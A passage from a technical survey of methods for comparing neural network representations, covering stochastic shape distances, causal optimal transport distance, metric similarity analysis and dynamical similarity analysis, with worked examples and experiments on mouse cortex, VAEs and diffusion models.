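A large distance doesn't imply that two networks compute different functions either. Theiss and colleagues constructed networks that compute the same function with very different geometry. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) tested how often trained networks show this mismatch. Usable information is how much a representation can reduce the prediction loss of a chosen family of predictors. If the family contains only linear predictors, information that takes a nonlinear calculation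 to extract does not count.

They measured representational similarity as the share of one representation's variance that a map from the chosen family can reconstruct from the other, taking the lower value of the two directions. If the family consists of rotations and reflections with a free overall scale, the largest possible share is exactly cos²θ. They measured functional similarity with model stitching, which passes the output of one network's layer through a trained map into the remaining layers of another. The score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the second network's original accuracy, again taking the lower value of the two directions.

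Almudévar and Ortega proved that two representations support the same performance on every task computed from the input if maps from a given family can perfectly reconstruct each representation from the other and the family is closed under composition. Rotations are closed under composition. But the proof covers only perfect reconstruction, so it does not show how small a nonzero distance must be for performance to be similar.

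Their experiments partly fill this gap. They trained or downloaded 58 image models and compared 12,459 pairs of layers. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that stitching preserved more than 95% of the accuracy also approached 1. But many pairs with low similarity also passed this test. This makes sense because classifying an image requires only part of the information in it. One network might keep the slant of a handwritten digit and another discard it, yet both could identify the digit.

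Functional similarity also depends on how detailed the task is. Almudévar and Ortega took networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and stitched them again for its 20 broader categories. Functional similarity was almost always at least as high for the broad categories, although the representations hadn't changed. These results come only from supervised image models, and convolutional networks were never compared with fully connected ones. Classification tasks also probably depend on fairly strong directions, so the experiments provide little evidence about tasks that use weak ones.

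### Which neurons carry a feature

Two networks with identical readouts can distribute a feature differently across their neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to pictures of the digit seven with strength 1, and a second neuron never responds. Rotating these responses by 45 degrees gives two neurons that both respond to sevens with strength 0.71. The shape distance between the original and the rotated version is zero, but silencing the first neuron removes the feature from the original and only weakens it in the rotated version.

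Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tested whether training can change how responses are organised across neurons while standard similarity scores stay the same. They distinguish the decoding manifold, which has one point per input, as in a shape metric, from the encoding manifold, which has one point per neuron. In the encoding manifold, neurons with similar responses lie close together. A population of specialised neurons therefore forms separate clusters, while one with graded, overlapping preferences forms a continuum.

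The experiment used small convolutional networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Half were trained with an added loss that pulled together the responses of neurons with the same preferred digit. The analysis covered the 800 units just before the output, using 20 random seeds for each kind of training. The similarity scores in the table compare each group with ordinarily trained networks.

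| | Ordinary training | With clustering loss |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes score | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Encoding similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on normal images | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The groups differed significantly in encoding similarity, but not in Procrustes score, CKA or RSA. Encoding similarity is based on Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which matches two point clouds by comparing the distances within each. The Procrustes score is 1 minus the squared Procrustes distance between matrices of norm 1, or 2 cos θ − 1, so the two Procrustes scores correspond to angles of about 13 and 14 degrees. In Procrustes distance, networks trained with the clustering loss were about as far from ordinary networks as ordinary networks with different seeds were from each other.

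The experiment shows that the organisation of neurons can change substantially with little effect on Procrustes distance. The evidence that this changed the networks' behaviour is weaker. Accuracy differed significantly when Bertram and colleagues averaged over the heavier blur levels, but not at any single level. The clustering loss also changed how selective the neurons were and how they were connected, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of clustering. The Procrustes score also used only 15 principal components, so it could miss differences in directions with less variance.

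Procrustes distance did register some of the change. In a separate series of networks, the strongest clustering loss lowered the encoding similarity to the baseline from 1 to 0.284 and the Procrustes score from 1 to 0.925.

Bertram and colleagues also compared two samples of about 100 neurons with the full population, in each of 12 sets of recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex and in five artificial networks. One sample covered the encoding manifold broadly, and the other consisted of ten tight clumps. In the mouse data, the two Procrustes scores never differed by more than 0.03, and the clumped sample sometimes scored higher. The artificial networks showed larger gaps. In a video-recognition network, for example, the broad sample scored 0.93 and the clumped one 0.88.

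These results mean that a small Procrustes distance is not evidence that two networks use the same circuits. Metrics that match single neurons, such as soft matching distance, are better suited to comparing circuits. The results do not count against using Procrustes distance to measure what a population represents.

### Distances along a curved surface

Procrustes distance also ignores how the responses connect to one another. If inputs vary continuously in two ways, such as the position and size of an object, a layer's responses form a two-dimensional surface in activation space. The surface has an extrinsic geometry, given by straight-line distances through that space, and an intrinsic geometry, given by distances along the surface. Rolling up a sheet of paper changes the straight-line distances between its points but not the distances along the sheet.

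*Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* introduces metric similarity analysis (MSA), which compares the intrinsic geometries of representations. At each input p, the Jacobian matrix J(p) describes how the responses change as the input moves slightly in each direction along the surface of inputs. The pullback metric, J(p)ᵀJ(p), gives the lengths and angles of these small movements in activation space.

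MSA compares the pullback metrics of two networks at the same input. In each direction, take the squared length of a small movement in one network and divide it by the squared length in the other. If r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest of these ratios, the local distance is

1 − √(r_min/r_max).

The local distance between two networks at an input is zero if one network stretches every direction by the same factor relative to the other. MSA averages these local distances over the inputs.

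For a worked example, let x₁ and x₂ run from −1 to 1, and let k be a positive whole number. One network maps the inputs to a flat sheet, (kπx₁, x₂, 0). The other rolls the sheet into a cylinder, (cos kπx₁, sin kπx₁, x₂). Both have the same pullback metric at every point, so their MSA distance is zero. The angular shape distance satisfies

cos²θ = 4/(k²π² + 1),

which gives 52.7 degrees for k = 1 and 86.4 degrees for k = 10.

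Here Procrustes distance detects a difference that matters to a linear readout. The flat sheet allows perfect recovery of x₁. The best linear readout from the cylinder explains a share 6/(k²π²) of its variance, which is 61% for k = 1 and less than 1% for k = 10. Beyond k = 1, the cylinder also wraps over itself, so inputs with different x₁ produce identical responses. No readout, linear or not, can tell those inputs apart, and the MSA distance is still zero. (A spiral roll whose layers do not touch would avoid this overlap.)

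The opposite case starts with a flat sheet and adds fine ripples within its plane, where ε controls their size:

(x₁ + ε cos²(x₁/ε), x₂ + ε sin²(x₂/ε²), 0).

No point moves farther than √2 ε, so the Procrustes distance approaches zero as ε shrinks. But the ripples also become steeper, and the MSA distance approaches its maximum of 1. With ε = 0.01, no point moves more than about 0.014, although the sheet stretches 101-fold along x₂ in some places.

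Trained networks can show a milder version of this effect. The MSA paper trained networks with 500 hidden neurons to classify a two-dimensional set of inputs. Small initial weights led to "rich" learning, in which the hidden layer develops features suited to the task. Large initial weights led to "lazy" learning, in which the hidden layer stays close to its random starting point. Rich and lazy networks had near-perfect similarity under Procrustes, but their similarity under MSA was low relative to the variation between seeds. The MSA differences were largest near the class boundaries, where rich networks stretched the surface.

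Procrustes distance partly detected this difference. Across variations in learning regime, task and random seed, Procrustes and MSA ranked the comparisons in the same order. They differed on the size of the difference, and similarity scores close to 1 can make real differences look negligible.

MSA also requires more information than a shape metric. Researchers need the network's function, to calculate its derivatives, and a description of the surface on which the inputs lie. For brain recordings, they would first have to fit a model to densely sampled responses. Procrustes distance requires only two activation matrices, so it can be used on sparse collections of images or sentences that do not lie on any known surface.

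## How are networks with noisy responses compared?

An activation matrix has one row per input, which assumes that a network gives the same response every time it receives that input. But if a mouse sees the same picture fifty times, its visual cortex produces fifty different patterns of activity. Some artificial networks are noisy too, such as a variational autoencoder (VAE), which turns an image into a probability distribution and draws a random sample from it. Researchers usually average the repeated responses and compare the averages, which discards the size and direction of the noise. Duong and colleagues extended shape metrics to compare whole distributions of responses.

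### Equal averages, different noise

Networks E and F each have two neurons, and both receive the same two inputs many times.

| Network | Average response to input 1 | Average response to input 2 | Noise variance, neuron 1 | Noise variance, neuron 2 | Errors in telling the inputs apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (−3, 0) | (3, 0) | 4 | 1 | 6.7% |
| F | (−3, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 | 4 | 0.13% |

The last column gives the error rate of the best possible guess about which input produced a single response, if the noise is Gaussian and independent across neurons and both inputs are equally common. Only neuron 1 helps tell the inputs apart. Its average responses to them differ by 6 in both networks, but its noise has a standard deviation of 2 in E and 1 in F. Guesses from E are therefore wrong about 50 times as often as guesses from F.

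E and F differ in the direction of their noise relative to the averages. Procrustes distance, CKA and CCA all treat the two networks as identical when applied to the averages. Measuring the total noise wouldn't distinguish them either, because the variances add up to 5 in both.

### One rotation for all inputs

Let Pₘ be the distribution of the first network's responses to input m, and Rₘ the distribution of the second network's responses. Write RₘQ for the second distribution after an orthogonal transformation Q of its neurons. The stochastic shape distance is

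d(P, R) = min √[(1/M) Σₘ D(Pₘ, RₘQ)²],

where the minimum runs over all orthogonal Q, and D is a distance between probability distributions, called the ground distance.

All M inputs share the same Q. If each input had its own rotation, any two average responses of equal length could be made to coincide, and the distance would ignore how the responses to different inputs are arranged.

The ground distance must be a metric, and it must not change when the same Q rotates both distributions. The proof for ordinary shape metrics then applies, with the root mean square of the M ground distances in place of Euclidean distance.

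### Choosing the ground distance

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common way to compare distributions, but it isn't a metric because it isn't symmetric. The KL divergence from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 to one with mean 3 and variance 4 is 1.44, while in the opposite direction it is 5.31. It also grows without limit as noise disappears. For two Gaussians with means 3 apart, it is 450 if both standard deviations are 0.1, and 45,000 if both are 0.01.

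Duong and colleagues use the 2-Wasserstein distance and the energy distance, both of which meet the requirements. These distances depend on how far apart responses are in activation space, so they stay finite as the noise shrinks. Without noise, the 2-Wasserstein distance is the Euclidean distance between the responses, and the stochastic shape distance becomes the Procrustes distance divided by √M.

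For Gaussians with means μ and ν and covariances Σ and Λ, the 2-Wasserstein distance has an exact formula:

W² = ‖μ − ν‖² + B(Σ, Λ)²,

where B is the Bures distance, applied here to covariances between neurons instead of kernel matrices. For a single neuron, B is the difference between the standard deviations. The distance between N(0, 1) and N(3, 4) is therefore

√[(0 − 3)² + (1 − 2)²] = √10, or about 3.16.

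For E and F, the averages match exactly without any rotation. The squared distance between the covariances is (2 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 2 for each input, so the stochastic shape distance is √2. A quarter turn would match the covariances instead, but the squared distance between each pair of averages would then be 18.

### Weighting averages against noise

The formula has one term for the averages and one for the noise, so a researcher can change their relative importance. With the mean weight w, the squared distance becomes

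d_w² = min (1/M) Σₘ [w‖μₘ − νₘQ‖² + (2 − w) B(Σₘ, QᵀΛₘQ)²].

| Mean weight | What the distance compares |
|---|---|
| w = 2 | Average responses only, as in Procrustes distance apart from a constant factor |
| w = 1 | Averages and covariances, by the 2-Wasserstein formula |
| w = 0 | Noise covariances only |

The distances at the two extremes give a lower bound on every distance between them:

d_w² ≥ (w/2) d₂² + (1 − w/2) d₀².

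It is only a lower bound because each extreme has its own best rotation, while d_w must use one rotation for both terms. For E and F, the averages match without a rotation and the covariances match after a quarter turn, so d₂ and d₀ are both zero. At w = 1 the distance is √2, a difference that a study reporting only the two extremes would miss.

### Finding the alignment

Ordinary Procrustes distance needs only one singular value decomposition. The stochastic version has no such formula, because Q also appears inside the Bures distance. Duong and colleagues get around this by writing each Bures distance as a minimum over another orthogonal matrix, Uₘ:

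B(Σₘ, QᵀΛₘQ) = min ‖Σₘ^½ − UₘΛₘ^½Q‖.

Q rotates the second network's neurons and is the same for every input. A covariance matrix has many possible square roots, and Uₘ selects the one that best matches the first network's noise for input m, without changing any response. Each input therefore needs its own Uₘ.

The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Keep Q fixed and find each Uₘ by solving a small orthogonal Procrustes problem.
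2. Keep every Uₘ fixed and find Q by solving one large Procrustes problem. Each average response contributes one row to the matrices, and each covariance contributes N rows.
3. Repeat until the distance stops falling.

Neither step can increase the distance, but the process can stop at the wrong rotation. Suppose the average responses of E and F move closer together, to (−1, 0) and (1, 0). If the algorithm starts with the averages aligned, both steps leave Q unchanged and the result is 1.41. Turning F by about 58 degrees would reduce the distance to 1.21, because the averages would match slightly worse but the covariances would match much better.

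This example is unusually symmetric, but the search can get caught in local minima in other cases too. Williams (2022) warns of this in the guide to the netrep software and advises running the search several times, with 50 random starts in the guide's example. By default, the code runs the search once, starting from the best alignment of the averages, which would return 1.41 in the example above. A search that stops too early overestimates the distance. If this happens for some pairs and not others, the results can violate the triangle inequality even though the true distances satisfy it.

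### Noise that isn't Gaussian

The Gaussian formula uses only means and covariances. If the responses aren't Gaussian, it still gives a metric on those quantities, but other differences between the responses don't affect the distance. Suppose one neuron responds with −1 or 1 with equal probability, and another has Gaussian responses with mean 0 and variance 1. Their means and variances are equal, so the formula gives a distance of zero.

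The energy distance makes no assumption about the form of the distributions. Let x and x′ be independent responses of one network to an input, and y and y′ independent responses of the other. The squared energy distance is

mean ‖x − y‖ − ½ mean ‖x − x′‖ − ½ mean ‖y − y′‖.

The energy distance compares the typical gap between the networks with the typical gaps within each network. For the two neurons above, it is 0.32.

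Only the first term depends on the rotation. To minimise it, netrep pairs every response of one network with every response of the other to the same input and solves a weighted Procrustes problem. It then solves the problem again with each pair's squared distance divided by the pair's current distance, so that the total approximates a sum of unsquared distances. With R repeats, each input has R² pairs, so 50 repeats give 2,500 pairs per input.

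When netrep estimates the within-network terms, it leaves out comparisons of a response with itself, which would make those terms too small. This correction can make an estimated squared distance negative, in which case the code replaces it with zero. The corrected estimates may also violate the triangle inequality. Duong and colleagues address such violations with metric repair, which makes the smallest changes to a table of estimated distances needed for every triangle to satisfy the inequality.

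### Toy networks

Duong and colleagues first tested the distance on 99 synthetic networks, each with two neurons and five inputs. Every network had the same average responses, equally spaced along a straight line. The noise had 11 levels of correlation between the neurons and 9 levels of overall size, so the networks formed an 11-by-9 grid. They then randomly rotated each network's responses, which hid this arrangement.

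They drew a two-dimensional map of the networks from the pairwise distances. At w = 1 the map recovered the grid. At w = 2 it didn't, because the averages were identical after rotation. Using the covariances alone also failed, because a quarter turn makes noise with a positive correlation match noise with an equally strong negative one. Energy distance gave a result similar to w = 1. This test confirms that the method works as designed, but only on networks built to differ solely in their noise.

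### Mouse visual cortex

The biological test used recordings from the primary visual cortex of 31 mice viewing six gratings (striped patterns) at different orientations and 119 natural scenes. Each image was shown 50 times, so Duong and colleagues could estimate a separate noise covariance for each image. They reduced the responses to 19 principal components and stabilised the covariances by shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate towards a simpler matrix.

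The distances between mice at w = 2 and w = 0 were similar in size and only weakly correlated, so two mice with similar average responses could have quite different noise. Relative to differences in averages, differences in covariance were larger for gratings than for natural scenes.

The number of images may have contributed to this reversal. A rotation in 19 dimensions has 171 free parameters, while the average responses to six gratings contain 114 numbers, so rotation can remove much of the difference between two mice's averages by chance. The 119 scenes provide 2,261 numbers, which makes chance matches much less likely. Covariances are harder to match by chance even with six images, because each has 190 distinct entries. Comparing the gratings with random sets of six scenes would separate this effect from a real difference in how the cortex responds.

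### Variational autoencoders

The largest experiment compared 1,800 VAEs, or over 1.6 million pairs, covering six training objectives, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds. VAEs suit the Gaussian formula well because the network outputs the mean and variances of a Gaussian distribution for each image, so there is no need to estimate them from samples.

Duong and colleagues predicted each network's random seed, training objective and disentanglement from its nearest neighbours. Disentanglement is the degree to which separate dimensions of the VAE represent separate properties, such as an object's size and position. They predicted certain attributes, including training hyperparameters, more accurately from stochastic distances than from distances between average responses.

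The noise may explain why a distance that ignores rotation can help predict disentanglement, even though rotating a VAE's dimensions mixes the properties together. These VAEs add noise independently to each dimension, so when the amount differs between dimensions, the directions of the noise mark the original axes. Rotating the averages and the noise together preserves the relation between them, which a comparison of averages alone misses.

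### Image classifiers with added noise

The last experiment used 339 ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 images, some of them with patches of random noise added to make the networks more robust. The networks differed in patch width, noise strength and random seed.

A ResNet gives the same response each time it receives the same image. Duong and colleagues varied the responses by adding fresh noise to every pixel of the test images, so the covariance of the responses describes how noise in the image spreads through the network. Maps of the networks based on average responses differed from those based on covariances, so two classifiers can respond similarly on average and still differ in how they pass on noise.

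Trained and untrained networks also showed a reversal like the one in mice. Untrained networks resembled the cortical responses to gratings, and trained networks resembled the responses to natural scenes. The resemblance is in the balance between differences in averages and differences in covariance. Many mechanisms could affect that balance, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the cortex processes gratings as an untrained network would.

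### How many repeats the noise requires

A covariance matrix for N neurons has N(N + 1)/2 distinct entries, but each repeat provides only N measurements. *Estimating Noise Correlations Across Continuous Conditions With Wishart Processes* (Nejatbakhsh, Garon and Williams, 2023) points out that with fewer repeats than neurons, the sample covariance is singular, meaning it shows no noise in some directions, although the true covariance has noise in every direction. With 100 neurons and 50 repeats, the sample covariance shows no noise in at least half of the directions.

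Sampling error can also make identical networks look different. Suppose two networks have the same average responses and the same noise, with variance 1 in each of 19 independent directions, and a researcher records 50 responses to each input. Before any alignment or shrinkage, the expected squared distance between their sample averages is about 0.8, but the squared Bures distance between their sample covariances is about 3.9. A covariance distance therefore needs a baseline, such as the distance between two halves of the same animal's recordings.

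The available remedies all rely on assumptions:

- **Shrinkage** reduces random error but biases the covariance towards the chosen target, often a matrix with no correlations between neurons.
- **Pooling across inputs** gives many more repeats but assumes that every input produces the same noise. A stochastic shape distance then cannot detect how the noise changes from one input to another.
- **Wishart process models**, which Nejatbakhsh, Garon and Williams propose, assume that similar inputs produce similar noise, so each covariance estimate borrows from neighbouring inputs. The models compared well with standard estimators on recordings from mouse visual cortex and monkey motor cortex. They suit inputs that vary smoothly, such as gratings at different angles, but a collection of unrelated photographs has no obvious neighbours.

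Comparing average responses takes far fewer repeats. Xiong and colleagues show that two responses per input are enough to estimate the squared Euclidean distance between kernel matrices without bias, even when noise is correlated across neurons. But their method removes the effect of noise from the comparison, so it could not distinguish E from F.

### Computing cost

Each round of the Gaussian algorithm requires a singular value decomposition for every input. Comparing K networks takes on the order of K²SMN³ operations, where S is the number of rounds, M the number of inputs and N the number of neurons. For one pair of 500-neuron layers, 1,000 inputs and 100 rounds, SMN³ is 12.5 trillion, about 33,000 times the 375 million operations that ordinary Procrustes distance requires. Using 50 random starts multiplies the number of operations by up to 50. The VAE experiment was feasible despite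 its 1.6 million pairs because each network had only about ten dimensions.

For wide layers, PCA reduces the computation and makes the covariances easier to estimate. But PCA on average responses would be a poor choice for studying noise, because it could remove a direction in which the noise is large but the averages barely vary.

### Alternatives

Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, tested stochastic shape metrics against other measures on nine artificial representations of the same 64 data points. Three of them encoded the points essentially along a single line, but no simple transformation turned one into another. A trained classifier could extract similar information from each. The three were similar according to most of the measures, but not according to stochastic shape metrics or linear CKA.

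A comparison that allows only rotations misses this similarity because it treats a bent line and a straight one as different shapes, even if a nonlinear classifier can read both. Murphy and colleagues propose two measures based on mutual information, which is how much one representation reveals about the other. One, a generalised variation of information, closely matched the comparison of classifier outputs, but it can violate the triangle inequality. Mutual information is also hard to estimate in high dimensions. The choice between a geometric measure and an information-based one depends on whether later processing can use any information present or only information in a particular geometric form.

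In the same test, Murphy and colleagues left out comparisons between one- and two-dimensional representations on the grounds that the stochastic shape metric required equal dimensions. The netrep code for the Gaussian version does require this, but mathematically the smaller representation can again be zero-padded, by adding neurons with zero mean and zero variance.

*A Flow Matching Framework for Neural Representational Dissimilarity* (2026) uses the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Flow matching learns a velocity field that moves samples from one distribution to another. The paper proves that different constraints on this field turn the divergence into existing measures, such as Euclidean distance between means or Mahalanobis distance, which also takes the noise covariance into account. For Gaussians with variance 1, the Jeffreys divergence is the squared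 distance between their means, so it can violate the triangle inequality. That would rule it out as the ground distance D, but it can still be used to compute the tables of differences between inputs that RSA compares.

Researchers have also applied stochastic shape distances to activity that changes over time, treating each moment as a separate input. The workshop paper *Disentangling recurrent neural dynamics with stochastic representational geometry* reports that this can distinguish noisy dynamics in two examples. However, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues later showed that this approach misses correlations between one moment and the next.

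## How are noisy responses that unfold over time compared?

When an animal plans and makes a movement, its neural activity follows a path through activation space that varies between attempts. Stochastic shape distances ignore how well activity at one moment predicts activity at the next, so Nejatbakhsh and colleagues developed a distance that accounts for this.

### What averages and variances miss

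In a recurrent network, activity at one time step affects activity at the next. A simple linear model is

x(t) = A(t)x(t − 1) + b(t) + H(t)z(t).

Here x(t) is a column of N responses. The matrix A(t) describes the recurrent dynamics, b(t) is the input drive from outside the network, and z(t) is fresh Gaussian noise, which H(t) scales and mixes. The average response m(t) and the covariance P(t) at each time step follow

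m(t) = A(t)m(t − 1) + b(t),

P(t) = A(t)P(t − 1)A(t)ᵀ + H(t)H(t)ᵀ.

The average depends only on the sum of the recurrent term and the input, so a change in the input b can hide a change in the dynamics A. The covariance does not depend on b, so it can reveal different dynamics in networks that share the same noise. But if the noise can differ too, a change in the noise term H can hide a change in A.

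A single neuron is enough to show this:

| | Recurrent weight | Input | Noise variance | Average | Variance | Correlation between successive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent neuron | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Memoryless neuron | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Procrustes distance between the averages is zero, and so is the stochastic shape distance for any mean weight w. Only the last column distinguishes the neurons.

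### Three matched systems

Galgali, Sahani and Mante constructed a harder example from three models of how a brain might accumulate evidence for a decision. The first has two stable points, and activity moves towards one or the other. The second has a line of stable points, so activity stays wherever the input pushes it. The third has one stable point, and activity leaks back to it. They chose the inputs so that all three models had the same average trajectories.

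Nejatbakhsh and colleagues matched the noise as well. They simulated the system with two stable points, which is the only nonlinear one, and recorded its averages and covariances. For the other two, they solved the equations above at each time step:

b(t) = m(t) − A m(t − 1),

H(t)H(t)ᵀ = P(t) − A P(t − 1)Aᵀ.

The second equation has a solution only if its right side has no negative eigenvalues. This means the recurrent dynamics alone must not produce more variance in any direction than the target has.

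The new distance, causal optimal transport distance, separated the three systems, but Procrustes distance and stochastic shape distance could not. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares fitted models of the dynamics, also separated them, but only with well-chosen settings.

### Matching without using the future

The causal distance starts from one covariance matrix, C. Stacking a network's N responses at each of T time steps gives a list of NT numbers, whose covariance is C. This matrix has a block for every pair of time steps, so it records how early activity varies with later activity.

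The next step factors C as LLᵀ, where the Cholesky factor L has zeros above its diagonal. If z is a list of NT independent standard Gaussian values, then m + Lz has the same averages and covariances as the network's responses. Because of the zeros in L, the response at time t depends only on noise from time t or earlier.

To compare two networks, feed the same noise to both factors. At each time step, an orthogonal matrix Rₜ may rotate the second network's noise, because rotation does not change the distribution of standard Gaussian noise. The adapted Bures distance is the smallest remaining difference:

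AB(C_X, C_Y) = min ‖L_X − L_Y diag(R₁, …, R_T)‖.

The neurons of the two networks also need aligning, with one orthogonal matrix Q for all time steps. With the mean weight w, the causal optimal transport distance satisfies

d² = min [w Σₜ ‖m_X(t) − Q m_Y(t)‖² + (2 − w) AB(C_X, C_Y^Q)²],

where C_Y^Q is the second covariance matrix after Q has transformed the neurons at every step. (The original paper's alpha equals 2 − w.)

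"Causal" here concerns time order, not the effects of interventions. When the matching pairs a run of one network with a run of the other, the second run up to time t may depend only on what the first has done by time t. *Adapted optimal transport between Gaussian processes in discrete time* (Gunasingam and Wong, 2024) states this as a condition on probabilities. Given the whole path of X, the distribution of Y's first t values must depend only on X's first t values. The same must hold with X and Y exchanged.

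The ordinary Bures distance between C_X and C_Y allows any rotation of all NT noise values together, including rotations that mix early noise with late noise. The adapted distance allows only some of these rotations, so it is never smaller than the ordinary distance. If there are no correlations across time, the causal distance reduces to a stochastic shape distance summed over time steps.

For a fixed Q, each Rₜ solves an ordinary Procrustes problem. Expanding the square gives

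AB² = tr C_X + tr C_Y − 2 Σₜ ‖(L_XᵀL_Y)ₜₜ‖∗,

where the subscript tt picks out the N-by-N block on the diagonal for time t. The ordinary Bures distance uses the nuclear norm of the whole matrix L_XᵀL_Y instead. For the persistent and memoryless neurons over two time steps, the adapted distance is 1.06 and the ordinary one is 0.78.

With one neuron, the diagonal blocks are single numbers. Gunasingam and Wong proved that in this case no other matching that respects time order gives a smaller distance, if neither covariance matrix is singular. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues knew of no such proof for several neurons, but *The geometry of the adapted Bures–Wasserstein space* (2026) uses later results to derive the closed form for processes of any dimension.

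Finding Q still requires a search that alternates between Q and the noise rotations Rₜ. As with stochastic shape distance, the search can stop at a rotation that is not the best.

### An outcome revealed early

Let z be a standard Gaussian random variable and ε a small positive number. Over two time steps, process A takes the values (εz, z) and process B takes the values (0, z). Their paths are almost the same, but the first value determines the second in A and gives no information about it in B.

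| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesky factor of A | (ε, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cholesky factor of B | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| L_AᵀL_B | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

The traces of the two covariance matrices are 1 + ε² and 1. The nuclear norm of L_AᵀL_B is 1, so the squared Bures distance is 2 + ε² − 2 = ε². Both diagonal entries of L_AᵀL_B are zero, so the squared adapted distance is 2 + ε². With ε = 0.1, the Bures distance is 0.1 and the adapted distance is 1.42.

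The ordinary matching pairs runs that end at the same value. This breaks the time-order rule, because the first step of A would then predict the second step of B, which B's own first step cannot do. Under the rule, the final values have to be independent, and the average squared difference between two independent standard Gaussian values is 2. (Nejatbakhsh and colleagues print √(1 + ε²) for this case because of a mistake in the Cholesky factor of A. Their own definition gives √(2 + ε²).)

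The result assumes a perfect recording of the first step. Adding independent measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the first step of both processes reduces the adapted distance at ε = 0.1 from 1.42 to 0.77, because the first step of A then predicts the second less well. The ordinary distance stays at about 0.1.

### Planning and moving

Neurons in the motor cortex are active before a movement as well as during it. Preparatory activity lies mostly in directions that do not drive the muscles, so an animal can plan a reach without starting it. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues modelled this with a two-dimensional system. Activity first builds up along a preparatory axis by an amount that determines the coming movement, then rotates 90 degrees onto a readout axis. A second system contains only a noisy copy of the readout, so its early activity does not predict the movement.

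When preparatory activity was strong, Procrustes distance, stochastic shape distance, causal distance and DSA all separated the two systems. The stochastic and causal distances used w = 0, so they compared only covariances. In recordings, preparatory activity is often weak compared with movement activity. As the preparatory axis shrank, Procrustes distance and stochastic shape distance approached zero, while causal distance and DSA levelled off.

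The last two methods have one advantage in the model because shrinking the axis reduces the signal and its noise by the same factor, so early activity predicts the movement as well as before. In a real recording, measurement noise would not shrink with the signal, and the causal distance would fall as it did in the two-step example.

### Image generation

A latent diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise in a compressed space, removing the noise in many small steps, and decoding the final point into a picture. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion, v1-1 and v1-2, on ten prompts, including "bird", "car" and "toy". They generated 60 trajectories for each combination of model, prompt and random seed, using three seeds, which gave 60 datasets. The compressed space has 16,384 dimensions, so they reduced each dataset to ten principal components.

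| Measure | Same prompt closer than different prompts? | Similar pattern in both models? |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | No | No |
| DSA | No | No |
| Stochastic shape distance | Yes | Yes |
| Causal distance | Yes | Yes |

The images decoded from the average trajectories were almost indistinguishable across prompts, which may explain why Procrustes distance failed. The pattern of distances barely changed once the analysis included six or more principal components.

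This experiment is good evidence for including the noise but not the time order, because stochastic shape distance did as well as causal distance. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues judged the patterns by eye, without a classification score.

Estimating the causal distance from too few trajectories is also a problem. A sample covariance from 60 trajectories has rank at most 59, and six time steps in ten dimensions already give 60 variables. Unless the estimate is regularised, the first six steps appear to fully determine all later ones. This error distorts when information appears to become available, which is what the causal distance is meant to capture.

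### Dynamical similarity analysis

DSA asks whether two systems follow the same rule from one moment to the next, even if their paths have different shapes. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, compute it in four steps:

1. Join each response to a number of earlier responses, called delays. With enough delays, a linear rule can approximate nonlinear dynamics.
2. Reduce the result to r dimensions, where r is the rank.
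3. Fit a matrix A that predicts the next time step from the current one.
4. Compare the two fitted matrices by min ‖A_X − QA_YQᵀ‖, where the minimum runs over all orthogonal Q.

The first test of DSA used 240 recurrent networks trained to remember the latest pulse on each of three channels. Earlier research had found that such networks solve the task with the same arrangement of stable points. Procrustes distance grouped the networks by architecture, while DSA placed them all close together. The second test used the three decision models with matched averages but unmatched noise, with 100 networks of each kind. A simple classifier identified the kind of network almost perfectly from DSA distances.

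DSA also worked as intended on a ring attractor, a network whose stable states form a closed loop. Bending the loop into a different shape left the angular DSA distance between 0.05 and 0.12. The distance jumped to almost π/2 when the network changed from an open line of stable states into a closed ring.

The number of delays and the rank varied widely between these experiments and later ones:

| Experiment | Delays | Rank |
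|---|---|---|
| Memory task | 75 | 100 |
| Decision models with matched averages | 100 | 50 |
| Bending a ring | 10 | 1,000 |
| Opening a ring into a line | 10 | 100 |
| Identifying learning rules in image networks | 4 | 45 |
| Diffusion models (Nejatbakhsh and colleagues) | 9 | 10 |

*Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) used 33 delays, spaced six time steps apart. Ostrow and colleagues suggest choosing settings by how well the fitted model predicts the data, a method that doesn't require knowing in advance which systems should differ. In the learning-rule experiment, accuracy was 88.5% with the main settings and averaged 81% over a wide range of others. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues found that some settings failed on the three fully matched systems, and reported the best ones.

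DSA and causal distance differ more clearly in how they handle noise. Random fluctuations help DSA because they show how a system responds when pushed off its usual path, but DSA does not compare the size of those fluctuations. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues demonstrated this with a single neuron whose next response is a multiple of its current one plus noise, using 1,000 ten-step trajectories in each dataset.

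| What differed | Procrustes | Stochastic shape distance | DSA | Causal distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent weight, with variance held at 1 | Not separated | Not separated | Separated | Separated |
| Noise level, with the same recurrent weight | Not separated | Separated | Not separated | Separated |

The second row follows from the equations. Doubling the noise in this system doubles every response, and the rule that predicts the next response from the current one stays the same.

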